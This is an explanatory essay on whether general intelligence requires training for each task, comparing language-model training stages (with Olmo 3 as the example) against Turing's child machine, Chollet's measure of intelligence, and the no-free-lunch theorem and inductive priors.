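# Does general intelligence require pretraining on each task? Human education and neural network training compared

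## How networks are trained, and how the comparison with people began

General intelligence, in a person or a machine, is loosely the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers dispute whether artificial neural networks have it, and one of the most common arguments against them concerns how they learn. A network does something well only after its developers have trained it on a lot of data, often data for that kind of task, while a person seems able to take up a new task at once. The usual reply is that evolution, childhood and years of school prepare people too. This comparison goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, before any of today's networks existed.

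### From random weights to a working model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The first layer of the network multiplies the input numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. In a language model, the input numbers represent a stretch of text divided into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The output numbers are the probabilities of each possible next token. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute released the data and the intermediate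 versions from every stage, so the models' development is unusually easy to follow from start to finish.

Addition is a convenient skill to follow through the stages. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a sample dialogue in which a questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause, gets the answer 105621. (The right answer is 105721.)

Before training, developers set every weight to a random value, a step called random initialisation. The values have to differ because units that start out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The network's design already favours some patterns over others, but the network cannot yet add. Given "34957 + 70764 =", it assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens the correct next token has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

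Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log q(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, zₜ for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. A probability of one in 100,000 gives a loss of 11.5, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

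θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practical systems use refined versions of this rule. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, each step averaged over about 4 million tokens, and the learning rate never exceeded 0.0003. Its pretraining consisted of well over a million of these small corrections, without anyone writing a rule for addition.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small network of 86 million weights from scratch on only arithmetic problems with solutions spelled out in Indonesian. The solutions followed GASING, a school method that calculates from left to right, the order in which a language model writes. The trained network solved more than 80% of problems that were not in its training data. Early on it depended on the written steps, but later it could also retrieve intermediate results without them, which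 Lumbantobing and Situngkir liken to mental arithmetic.

Networks can learn the parts of a sum in quite a different order from pupils. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, learn addition from the leading digit down, whereas a pupil starts with the units and carries leftwards. A half-trained network of this sort would tend to get the first digits of an answer such as 105721 right and the last digits wrong. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, the networks also learned the units digit early, then the rest from the front.

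Arithmetic is part of the general training data for large models. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, fits the weights to a broad body of text. For Olmo 3, this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Some of that text contains sums, and a network lowers its loss by getting them right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four pretrained models that had received no instruction tuning or arithmetic-specific fine-tuning. They answered between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions correctly.

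But pretraining is more selective than this may suggest. Near the end, in a stage they call midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues switched to 100 billion tokens of selected material with a large share of mathematics problems, code problems and instructions. The smaller model's average on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, which used less than 2% of its training tokens, then slipped to 54.4 after further training on longer documents. A critic can call this training for the task, while a defender can say that so few tokens worked only because of the trillions before them, and the scores are consistent with both views.

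A pretrained network continues text but does not consistently answer questions. Given a sum, it may write the answer and then ten more sums. Later training stages, called post-training, make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the developers train the network on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. For addition, the prompt is a request to add two numbers, and the response is a worked solution that shows the carries. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on about 2.25 million prompt-response pairs, including about 750,000 mathematics examples from a single collection. Other language models had written most of the solutions. Preference tuning, the next stage in the Olmo recipe, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse response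 to the better one.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require worked solutions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides it into two jobs: generating attempts, and computing updates to the weights from those attempts. For the addition example, a simple rule awards a point if the final number is 105721 and nothing otherwise. Training then makes attempts that scored better than the others on the same problem more probable, and the rest less probable. When every attempt succeeds, the scores are all the same, so the Olmo developers removed prompts that the model already solved too often. An easy sum would be unlikely to pass that filter, and this stage uses harder problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the larger model scored 73.5% after the worked examples, 76.0% after preference tuning and 76.8% after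 reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score to 80.6%.

Not all developers follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a variant of Olmo 3 that was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without worked examples in between.

Each of these stages changes the weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but a model can still pick up a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains a new sign, ⊕, and three examples in which it means "add the two numbers, then add one". A capable model will answer 34957 ⊕ 70764 with 105722, even if the sign never had that meaning in its training text. The network computes every next-token probability from all the text so far, so the examples change its input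 without changing the function it computes. Writing out the working helps for a similar reason, because a carry the model has written down becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next digit. What the model learned from the prompt is lost in a new conversation unless somebody supplies it again. Prompts also have a maximum length, which is about 65,000 tokens for Olmo 3.

For the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues give these times, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors:

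| Stage | Material | Time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main part | 5.5 trillion tokens of broad text | about 44.5 days | change |
| Midtraining | two runs of 100 billion selected tokens, then merged | about 1.5 days | change |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day | change |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million worked examples | about 2 days | change |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse responses | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days by cluster faults | change |
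| Reinforcement learning | problems with checkable answers | about 5 days, later 21 more | change |
| In-context learning | whatever is in the prompt | during use | stay fixed |

### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted a machine that could pass for an adult in written conversation, and he estimated how long it would take to write the whole program by hand. He thought the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, roughly half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to discard any work. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

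Instead of programming an adult mind directly, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He thought an adult mind was the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience.

Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped this was true, because the less mechanism the brain contains, the easier it should be to program something like it. He also allowed for the opposite design, a machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing likened this search to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural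 selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Part of the teaching could use rewards, which make the events leading up to them more likely to recur, and punishments, which make them less likely. But a pupil who learns only in this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. In reinforcement learning today, a right-or-wrong mark similarly carries at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, however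 long, while next-token prediction supplies a correction at every token.

Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw practical obstacles, since a machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and other children would make fun of it at school. But he took Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

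Turing said almost nothing about experience other than education. A few lines after listing it, he divides the problem into two parts, the child program and the education. The omission matters for the comparison with networks because much of what children learn, like most of the text in a pretraining corpus, was never meant as a lesson.

Turing had explored the idea before his 1950 paper. In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" and that human intelligence realises its potential only with suitable education.

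Later writers have been wary of the notebook. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) relates it to behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology in Turing's time, which cognitive science later rejected. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) finds close relatives of modern training methods in Turing's proposals, but notes that, according to research on children, curiosity drives more of their learning than outside reward does. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the sharpest criticism. It connects the notebook with John Locke's blank slate and with a habit among AI researchers of picturing the mind as a randomly initialised network that gets its skills from training data. Chollet calls this a fallacy, much like the earlier habit of picturing the mind as a mainframe computer. If he is right, the comparison can go wrong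 at the first of Turing's components. *Formal Raising* (2026) keeps a more modest version, in which intelligence results from structured development and machines need not imitate children literally.

### The dispute in its everyday form

Outside academic papers, the comparison tends to come up when somebody claims that AI has become general and somebody else denies it. Those making the claim complain that sceptics will never be satisfied, because there will always be some domain for which a system needs new data. In their account, sceptics dismissed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, because it could play only Go. Sceptics then said its successor, AlphaZero, was not general enough either, although it also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. The same people argue that humans are not so different, since they train for years to do a single job, find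 it hard to change to another, and cannot become good at tennis without learning the rules.

The other side holds that a general system can learn any task a person can, and that a program that needs its training set rebuilt for each task does not qualify. A surgeon who retrains as an electrical engineer uses the same brain, without erasing it first. People also switch between small tasks all day without retraining, and they learn to play tennis even though human DNA was not designed for it. One objection is that evolution prepared the brain for hundreds of millions of years before anyone's first lesson, so a newborn is hardly untrained. The reply is that calculus is much too recent to be in the genes.

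Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms differently. "The system" can mean a trained network with its weights fixed or the procedure that produced it. AlphaZero's developers used one procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, so the result could be described as one general learner or three narrow players. It is also unclear what makes a task new. Adding two numbers that a network has never added before is surely another instance of the same kind of task, but chess after Go may not be. Another open question is whether a rule picked up from a prompt counts as learned if the weights never change. For humans, it is unclear how much of evolution, childhood and school should count as training, and in what units anyone could compare it with trillions of tokens of text.

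## The argument that a general intelligence should not need training for each task

People who say that a network is not general because its developers have to retrain it for each task are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. A general intelligence can take up new kinds of task at modest cost.
2. Neural networks perform well only on the kinds of task that their training covered.
3. People do not have this limitation.

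The conclusion of this per-task argument, that neural networks are not generally intelligent, follows from the first two premises alone. The premise about people is there to show that the standard is fair. If people also did well only where something had prepared them for that kind of task, the standard would disqualify them too, and most readers would reject the standard rather than conclude that nobody is generally intelligent.

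The argument also has a gap, because taking up a new kind of task means learning it, while the premise about networks concerns what they can already do. A network that plays a game badly at first might still learn it with little training. To close the gap, a critic has to add that networks need a lot of training to learn a new kind of task.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, against claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. They find current systems lacking in several ways, including transfer between domains "without task-specific tuning". They distrust high benchmark scores because developers increasingly train on the benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them.

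The word "only" in the premise about networks is probably too strong. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a milder claim. It uses a distinction from psychology between crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Its author thinks training gives language models a lot of crystallised intelligence, but that their fluid intelligence is very weak for their level of skill in the areas they trained on. The author once expected that human-level performance on the SAT, the American college admission test, would mean AGI, but then saw models do well on it while staying mediocre at many other tasks. The author also thinks that there is no sharp boundary between the two forms of intelligence, and that the evidence on how fluid the models are is mixed. The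 premise then becomes a claim about how steeply performance drops outside the training data, which is easier to defend but no longer justifies denying outright that the models are general.

### What "not needing training" could mean

Taken literally, not needing training for a task means doing it without any learning, and people fail that standard. As Chollet points out, no one is born knowing chess. The standard also favours machines that lack general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would pass where a child would fail, because its programmers had built in its knowledge of chess. Neither the program nor what they learned from building it carried over to anything but similar board games.

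It is more reasonable to expect a system to manage a new task with the rules, some instructions and a few examples, but without a large data set. People often can, as when a newcomer to a card game plays a legal hand after a short explanation. Trained networks sometimes can too. A language model may work out the meaning of the invented sign ⊕ from three examples in its prompt. But people need years of practice to play the violin well. "Modest cost" therefore has to mean something like the training needed for basic competence, or the premise about people is false for many of the skills they are proudest of.

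It is hard to test whether a system can do a task without training for it, because developers often know the task in advance. Chollet distinguishes the ability to handle situations that are new to the system from the ability to handle those that are also new to its developers. In the 1960s, a programmer named Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It needed no data set, but only because Evans had already worked out how to solve such puzzles and had written the method into the code. In Chollet's view, the developer solves the test in such cases.

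One can also require that a general system need no more experience of a task than a person does. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) applies this standard to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and estimates that human professionals learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Such comparisons depend on whether a person's earlier experience counts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another LessWrong essay, rejects the familiar claim that people learn to drive in thirty hours, arguing that the lessons only fine-tune a learner who has already had about two decades of pretraining.

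A critic can accept this and still ask how much training each further skill requires. An educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. If a pretrained network needs a hundred times as many examples as that person, the gap is harder to explain because both have already had long preparation.

The serious dispute is about whether a system needs a data set for each task and how much experience it needs overall. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A language model that learns a game from a rulebook in its prompt needs no data set for that game, but it may have been trained on far more text than any person could read. A violinist needs thousands of hours of practice at one task, but that is by definition no more experience than a person needs.

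### Where one task ends and the next begins

The argument relies on counting kinds of task, but people don't agree on how to count them. Chollet formally defines a task as a stored state, a rule that generates situations, a rule that scores responses and gives feedback, and a rule that updates the state after each response. Chess is a task, and a particular board position is a situation. This fits the everyday distinction between a kind of task and an instance of it, but it does not determine how broad a kind of task can be. The rule that generates situations could toss a coin to choose between a chess position and a Go position, and the two games would then count as one task.

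The same problem comes up with real systems. The program OpenAI Five beat top players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet concludes that it did not even generalise to Dota 2. Someone who took the restricted game as the task would say that the program had mastered it.

*LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3*, also on LessWrong, pairs Chess, Go and Connect 4 with invented games (Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses, respectively) of similar complexity, but different enough that someone good at one game in a pair would not be good at the other. Suppose a network that plays chess well plays Fantastical Chess badly. If each game is its own kind of task, this is what we should expect under the per-task argument. If both belong to a single kind, chess-like board games, the network has failed on a new instance of a kind that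 its training covered, which is arguably worse. If the network instead plays both games well, the result is evidence of generality if they are separate kinds of task, but unremarkable if they are the same kind.

A strong human chess player should not be strong at Fantastical Chess either, if the game works as designed. But a person could probably play legal and fairly sensible moves soon after reading the rules. Whether a person or a neural network needs training for each task therefore depends on how well they are expected to play, as well as on how tasks are divided.

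Both people and networks bring a lot of preparation to a new programming language. A programmer who knows five languages will recognise the loops, functions and variables in a sixth. Learning the sixth quickly is impressive transfer if each language is a separate kind of task, but only another instance of a familiar kind if all programming counts as one. Whichever description applies to the programmer should also apply to a network that writes a working program after reading the new language's manual in its prompt.

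Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that language models have produced correct proofs for some open problems, but they do not think this changes the assessment. The training data could not have contained these proofs, because nobody had proved the statements before. However, developers train models heavily to prove theorems. A critic who treats theorem proving as a single kind of task can therefore accept any number of new proofs and still say that networks do well only on the kinds of task their training covered.

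Next-token prediction is the extreme case. If it counts as one task, it includes everything a language model does with text. The premise about networks is then true but empty, because any written problem is an instance of the kind the network trained on. If tasks are counted by subject matter, the same training contains thousands of them, such as adding numbers, translating a menu, or guessing the next move in a printed chess game. Nobody assembled a separate data set for most of these, so the same network now looks like a learner that picked up many kinds of task from one general procedure. Human tasks can be counted just as broadly, since getting by in the world is one task if next-token prediction is.

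A fair test would divide tasks into the same kinds for people and networks, and the testers would choose those kinds before seeing the results. If the kinds are very broad, people are as limited as networks, since they do well only at what human life has prepared them for. If the kinds are very narrow, networks constantly do well on kinds that were missing from their training, such as a sum that nobody has written down before. The per-task argument is most likely to hold for kinds between these extremes. Bouchard cautions that a model has not generalised if it can do more things because its training included more things.

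Another option is to grade novelty, as Chollet does. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task. Broad generalisation means coping with unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that belong to human life.

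### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Skill alone is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer a general ability to learn, because people can only get good at chess by using that ability.

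The formal version measures information by the length of programs. H(a) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b as input, so it is close to zero if b already contains what is in a. Let "the solution" be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on a task. In slightly simplified symbols, the intelligence of a system is

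I = average over the tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that somebody values and that the system can learn well enough. θ is the skill level that counts as well enough, and ω is the value of reaching it. Anyone interested in human-like intelligence would set ω to zero for tasks that have no place in human life. C is a curriculum, the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a learner that gets there half the time scores lower than one that always does.

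G stands for generalisation difficulty:

G = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)

The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. G is the share of the real solution that cannot come from this program or from the system's starting state. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. When the training solution also works on the test, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

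P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts:

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution)

Only relevant information counts. A system that starts out knowing Roman law pays almost nothing for it when the task is chess.

E stands for experience, which adds up over the steps of training:

E = [1 / H(solution)] · Σ [H(solution | systemₜ) − H(solution | systemₜ, dataₜ)]

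Each step adds the relevant information in the data that the system did not yet have. Repeating a lesson adds something only for a learner that has not yet absorbed it.

Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, with ω and θ both equal to 1 and no chance of failure. The solution is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 500 of those bits, and G is 0.4 for both. The other 500 bits come in ten lessons of 50 bits each. The fast learner absorbs each lesson in one pass, so it receives 500 bits of experience. The slow learner absorbs only 10 bits per pass, so it needs five passes for each lesson. The lesson contains 50 bits that are new to it on the first pass, then 40, 30, 20 and 10, a total of 150. Over ten lessons, it receives 1,500 bits of experience.

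| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final skill | same | same |
| Lessons | 10 | 50 |
| Priors, P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experience, E | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Generalisation difficulty, G | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intelligence, G / (P + E) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two systems would score equally on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the slow learner is half as intelligent. The gap is smaller than the fivefold difference in lessons because the later lessons contained less that was new to the slow learner and both systems had the same head start.

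A third system might start with 950 of the 1,000 bits and learn the rest in a single lesson. Its priors and experience add up to 1, the same as for the fast learner. But its built-in knowledge leaves only 50 bits to learn, so neither G nor the score can be more than 0.05.

Chollet, however, accepts that learners can have priors, and objects to comparisons that ignore them. He says that most intelligent systems, including people and animals, "combine ample amounts of both priors and experience", and he thinks innate assumptions are why people learn some things so efficiently. He recommends building similar assumptions into machines, and he designed his puzzle benchmark, ARC, around them.

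A critic therefore cannot use this definition to dismiss a network just because it has been pretrained. The score depends on where pretraining enters the formula. If measurement starts before pretraining, the text counts as experience (E), including every repetition that a slow learner needed. If it starts afterwards, the relevant knowledge that the network kept counts as priors (P). Starting afterwards may seem to help the network, because P can never exceed 1 while E can, but it also reduces G. The same choice arises for an adult's schooling. Chollet's set-up assumes a learner that starts every task with only its built-in priors, though he says that it could extend to lifelong learning.

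One practical objection is that nobody can calculate the score. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and nobody knows how many bits of relevant information a newborn or a pretrained network starts with. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying priors would be impractical. He offers the definition as a guide for research and does not claim that it is the only true one. To compare systems, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, the same scope and the same required skill, so that only their experience remains to be measured. This would work well for two similar machines but less well for a person and a language model, whose priors are probably very different.

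### Learning fast as the test

Bouchard argues that a system is generally intelligent only if it learns new things fast and from few examples. Having many skills is not enough if they took enormous amounts of data to acquire, because the world keeps changing. StarCraft players invent new strategies all the time, and a good professional who meets one may lose a few games and then adapt. AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended. According to Bouchard, some top players suspect that its win rate levelled off because the small pool of players at the highest rank kept meeting it and worked out how to beat it. Bouchard expects that an AI would have the advantage over a professional in a match of five games, but that the professional would have it in a match of a hundred games over a month. This is anecdote and conjecture, but it explains why the speed of learning might matter even to someone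 who cares only about results.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Judging by what systems can do, they think AGI has arrived. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues place the leading language models at the first two levels. Their answer to the complaint about data appears in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who needed a single year.

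That is true of chess at one moment. But the per-task argument is about the next task, and if both masters then had to learn Go, most people would bet on the one who had needed only a year for chess. Still, the example somewhat weakens Bouchard's position. Nobody would say that the ten-year master lacks general intelligence, so learning ten times more slowly than someone else does not in itself rule it out. If a factor of 2,500 does, there must be a threshold somewhere, and Bouchard does not say where it is or why.

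Bouchard also argued that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Language models have since produced proofs of open problems, so that claim is out of date.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by results at all. In principle, a large enough look-up table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, and nobody would call the table intelligent. A test of learning speed that looks only at behaviour has the same problem. If the table had an entry for every possible conversation, including those in which someone teaches it a new game, it would seem to learn the game at once. Chollet's formula handles this case better, giving the table a score close to zero because it contains everything it will ever need from the start and has nothing left to generalise.

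### Giving up on generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the idea that people are general. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly difficult today to write a program that plays much better. Chollet gives a similar example from route planning. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

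Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They argue that no system with finite resources can meet a definition that covers all tasks, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about the limits of any single learning method. They think that intelligence defined by human abilities should not be called "general". This includes Chollet's definition, since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

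In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. On this view, needing training for each task would not count against a network unless it took a long time to adapt. They expect the best results from specialists, and would not want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

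Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They say that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

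The reply succeeds against the claim about what brains can do in principle, but the per-task argument does not depend on that claim. It needs only the weaker premise that people can learn new kinds of task within the range of human life. Carlsen's example supports this premise, because he learned chess even though evolution did not prepare anyone for chess in particular. Computers play chess better than people do, which shows how low the limit of human skill is. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They consider the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

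Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. They say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it would affect the results, because a system may adapt quickly to programming and slowly to plumbing. They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, but speed of adaptation has no separate term for priors, so a system with a built-in protein-folding program would adapt to protein folding instantly. Comparing how fast a person and a pretrained network adapt would require deciding how much of what each brings to the task should count.

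## Inductive bias and random initialisation: what a learner has before any data

How quickly a system learns a new task depends partly on what it has before it sees any examples. It must have something, because examples alone never settle what is true of other cases. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an illustration in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* A learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to suggest another valid string. One learner suggests "3,4 -> 5" because it uses the number line. Another suggests "3,4 -> 3" because it favours strings that share characters with the original. Both suggestions fit the data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one over the other.

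More data narrows the set of rules that fit, but never to a single rule. Suppose a network has trained on a million correct sums. A rule that agrees with addition on those sums and gives zero for every other pair of numbers fits the training data perfectly. People would reject this rule because they prefer uniform rules, but that preference does not come from the sums.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

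In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, for questions with two possible answers, every learner averages 50% accuracy on inputs it has not seen if all ways of assigning answers to inputs are equally likely. A learner here is any procedure that turns labelled examples into predictions, such as a neural network, a person or a coin toss.

A case with three-bit inputs is small enough to check by hand. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111, and each has the label 0 or 1. The learner sees five of them:

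000 → 0, 001 → 0, 010 → 0, 011 → 0, 100 → 1

Each learner has to predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111. Learner A uses the rule that the label equals the first bit, so it predicts 1 for all three. Learner B treats 100 as an exception and predicts 0 for all three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the missing labels, and the theorem assumes they are equally likely.

| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | A's correct guesses | B's correct guesses |
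|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other learner can do better. For each missing input, four of the eight rows have the label 0 and four have the label 1, so any guess is right in exactly half of them. Three guesses therefore average 1.5 correct. A learner that guesses at random also averages 1.5, because it only mixes fixed guesses that each average 1.5. The argument does not depend on the five known labels, so it holds for any labels and, with larger numbers, for any number of inputs.

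Most people would still bet on A because its rule is shorter. They may be right, but the theorem implies that this is a good bet only if simple rules are more common than the equal weighting assumes.

Goldfeder and colleagues use this theorem to argue against the idea of a fully general system. It applies equally to brains and networks, so it cannot support the claim that people are general and networks are not.

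### Why the world may not satisfy the assumption

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the assumption that all labellings are equally likely is badly wrong for real data. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which Chollet calls H. Almost all long strings of bits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string produces it. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is at most 1 in 2¹⁹, or about 1 in 500,000. If all labellings are equally likely, then the labels almost certainly contain no pattern to learn.

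Real labels contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on standard image and tabular data sets, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the data sets, the compressed network and a record of its errors took up much less space than the plain list of labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of data share a similar structure. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted the labels well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple functions. They conclude that the theorem should play no part in debates about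 how to build real learners.

Their evidence comes from data that people have already collected. Extending it to tasks that nobody has met yet is a generalisation from examples, and David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that using such reasoning to justify itself is circular. People manage to learn despite the same problem.

### How a prior saves data

A prior expresses an inductive bias as a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. One measure of its value is the number of observations it saves. Suppose the truth is one of 2³⁰ hypotheses, about a billion, and each observation answers a yes-or-no question. Each answer eliminates the hypotheses that predicted the opposite, but in the worst case at least half remain, so a learner needs at least 30 observations to be sure of finding the truth. If a correct prior has already cut the list to 2¹⁰ hypotheses, or 1,024,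 ten well-chosen observations can be enough. The prior has then saved at least 20 observations. If each observation eliminated only a tenth of the remaining hypotheses, cutting the list from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁰ would take 132 observations.

When a learner can only estimate error rates from samples, the saving is larger. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

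true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis that the learner selects, and n is the number of examples. For 99% confidence that the true error is at most five percentage points above the training error, the bound requires about 5,080 examples if there are 2³⁰ equally probable hypotheses, and about 2,310 if there are 2¹⁰.

The saving depends on the prior being right. If the truth is not among the 1,024 remaining hypotheses, no amount of data will lead the learner to it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore recommend soft biases, which make some hypotheses improbable but exclude none. In one experiment, they combined a small network that did well on small sets of images with a large network that did better on a large set, and penalised reliance on the large network. The combination worked well on both the small sets and the large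 one.

The best-known prior of this kind comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s that a hypothesis should lose half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−K(h))

K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis h. If one hypothesis takes ten bits more than another, it starts out 1,024 times less probable. The prior covers every hypothesis that a program can express, and it comes with mathematical guarantees about prediction. But no program can calculate K in general, so nobody can use the prior exactly. Even a brute-force search is impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years.

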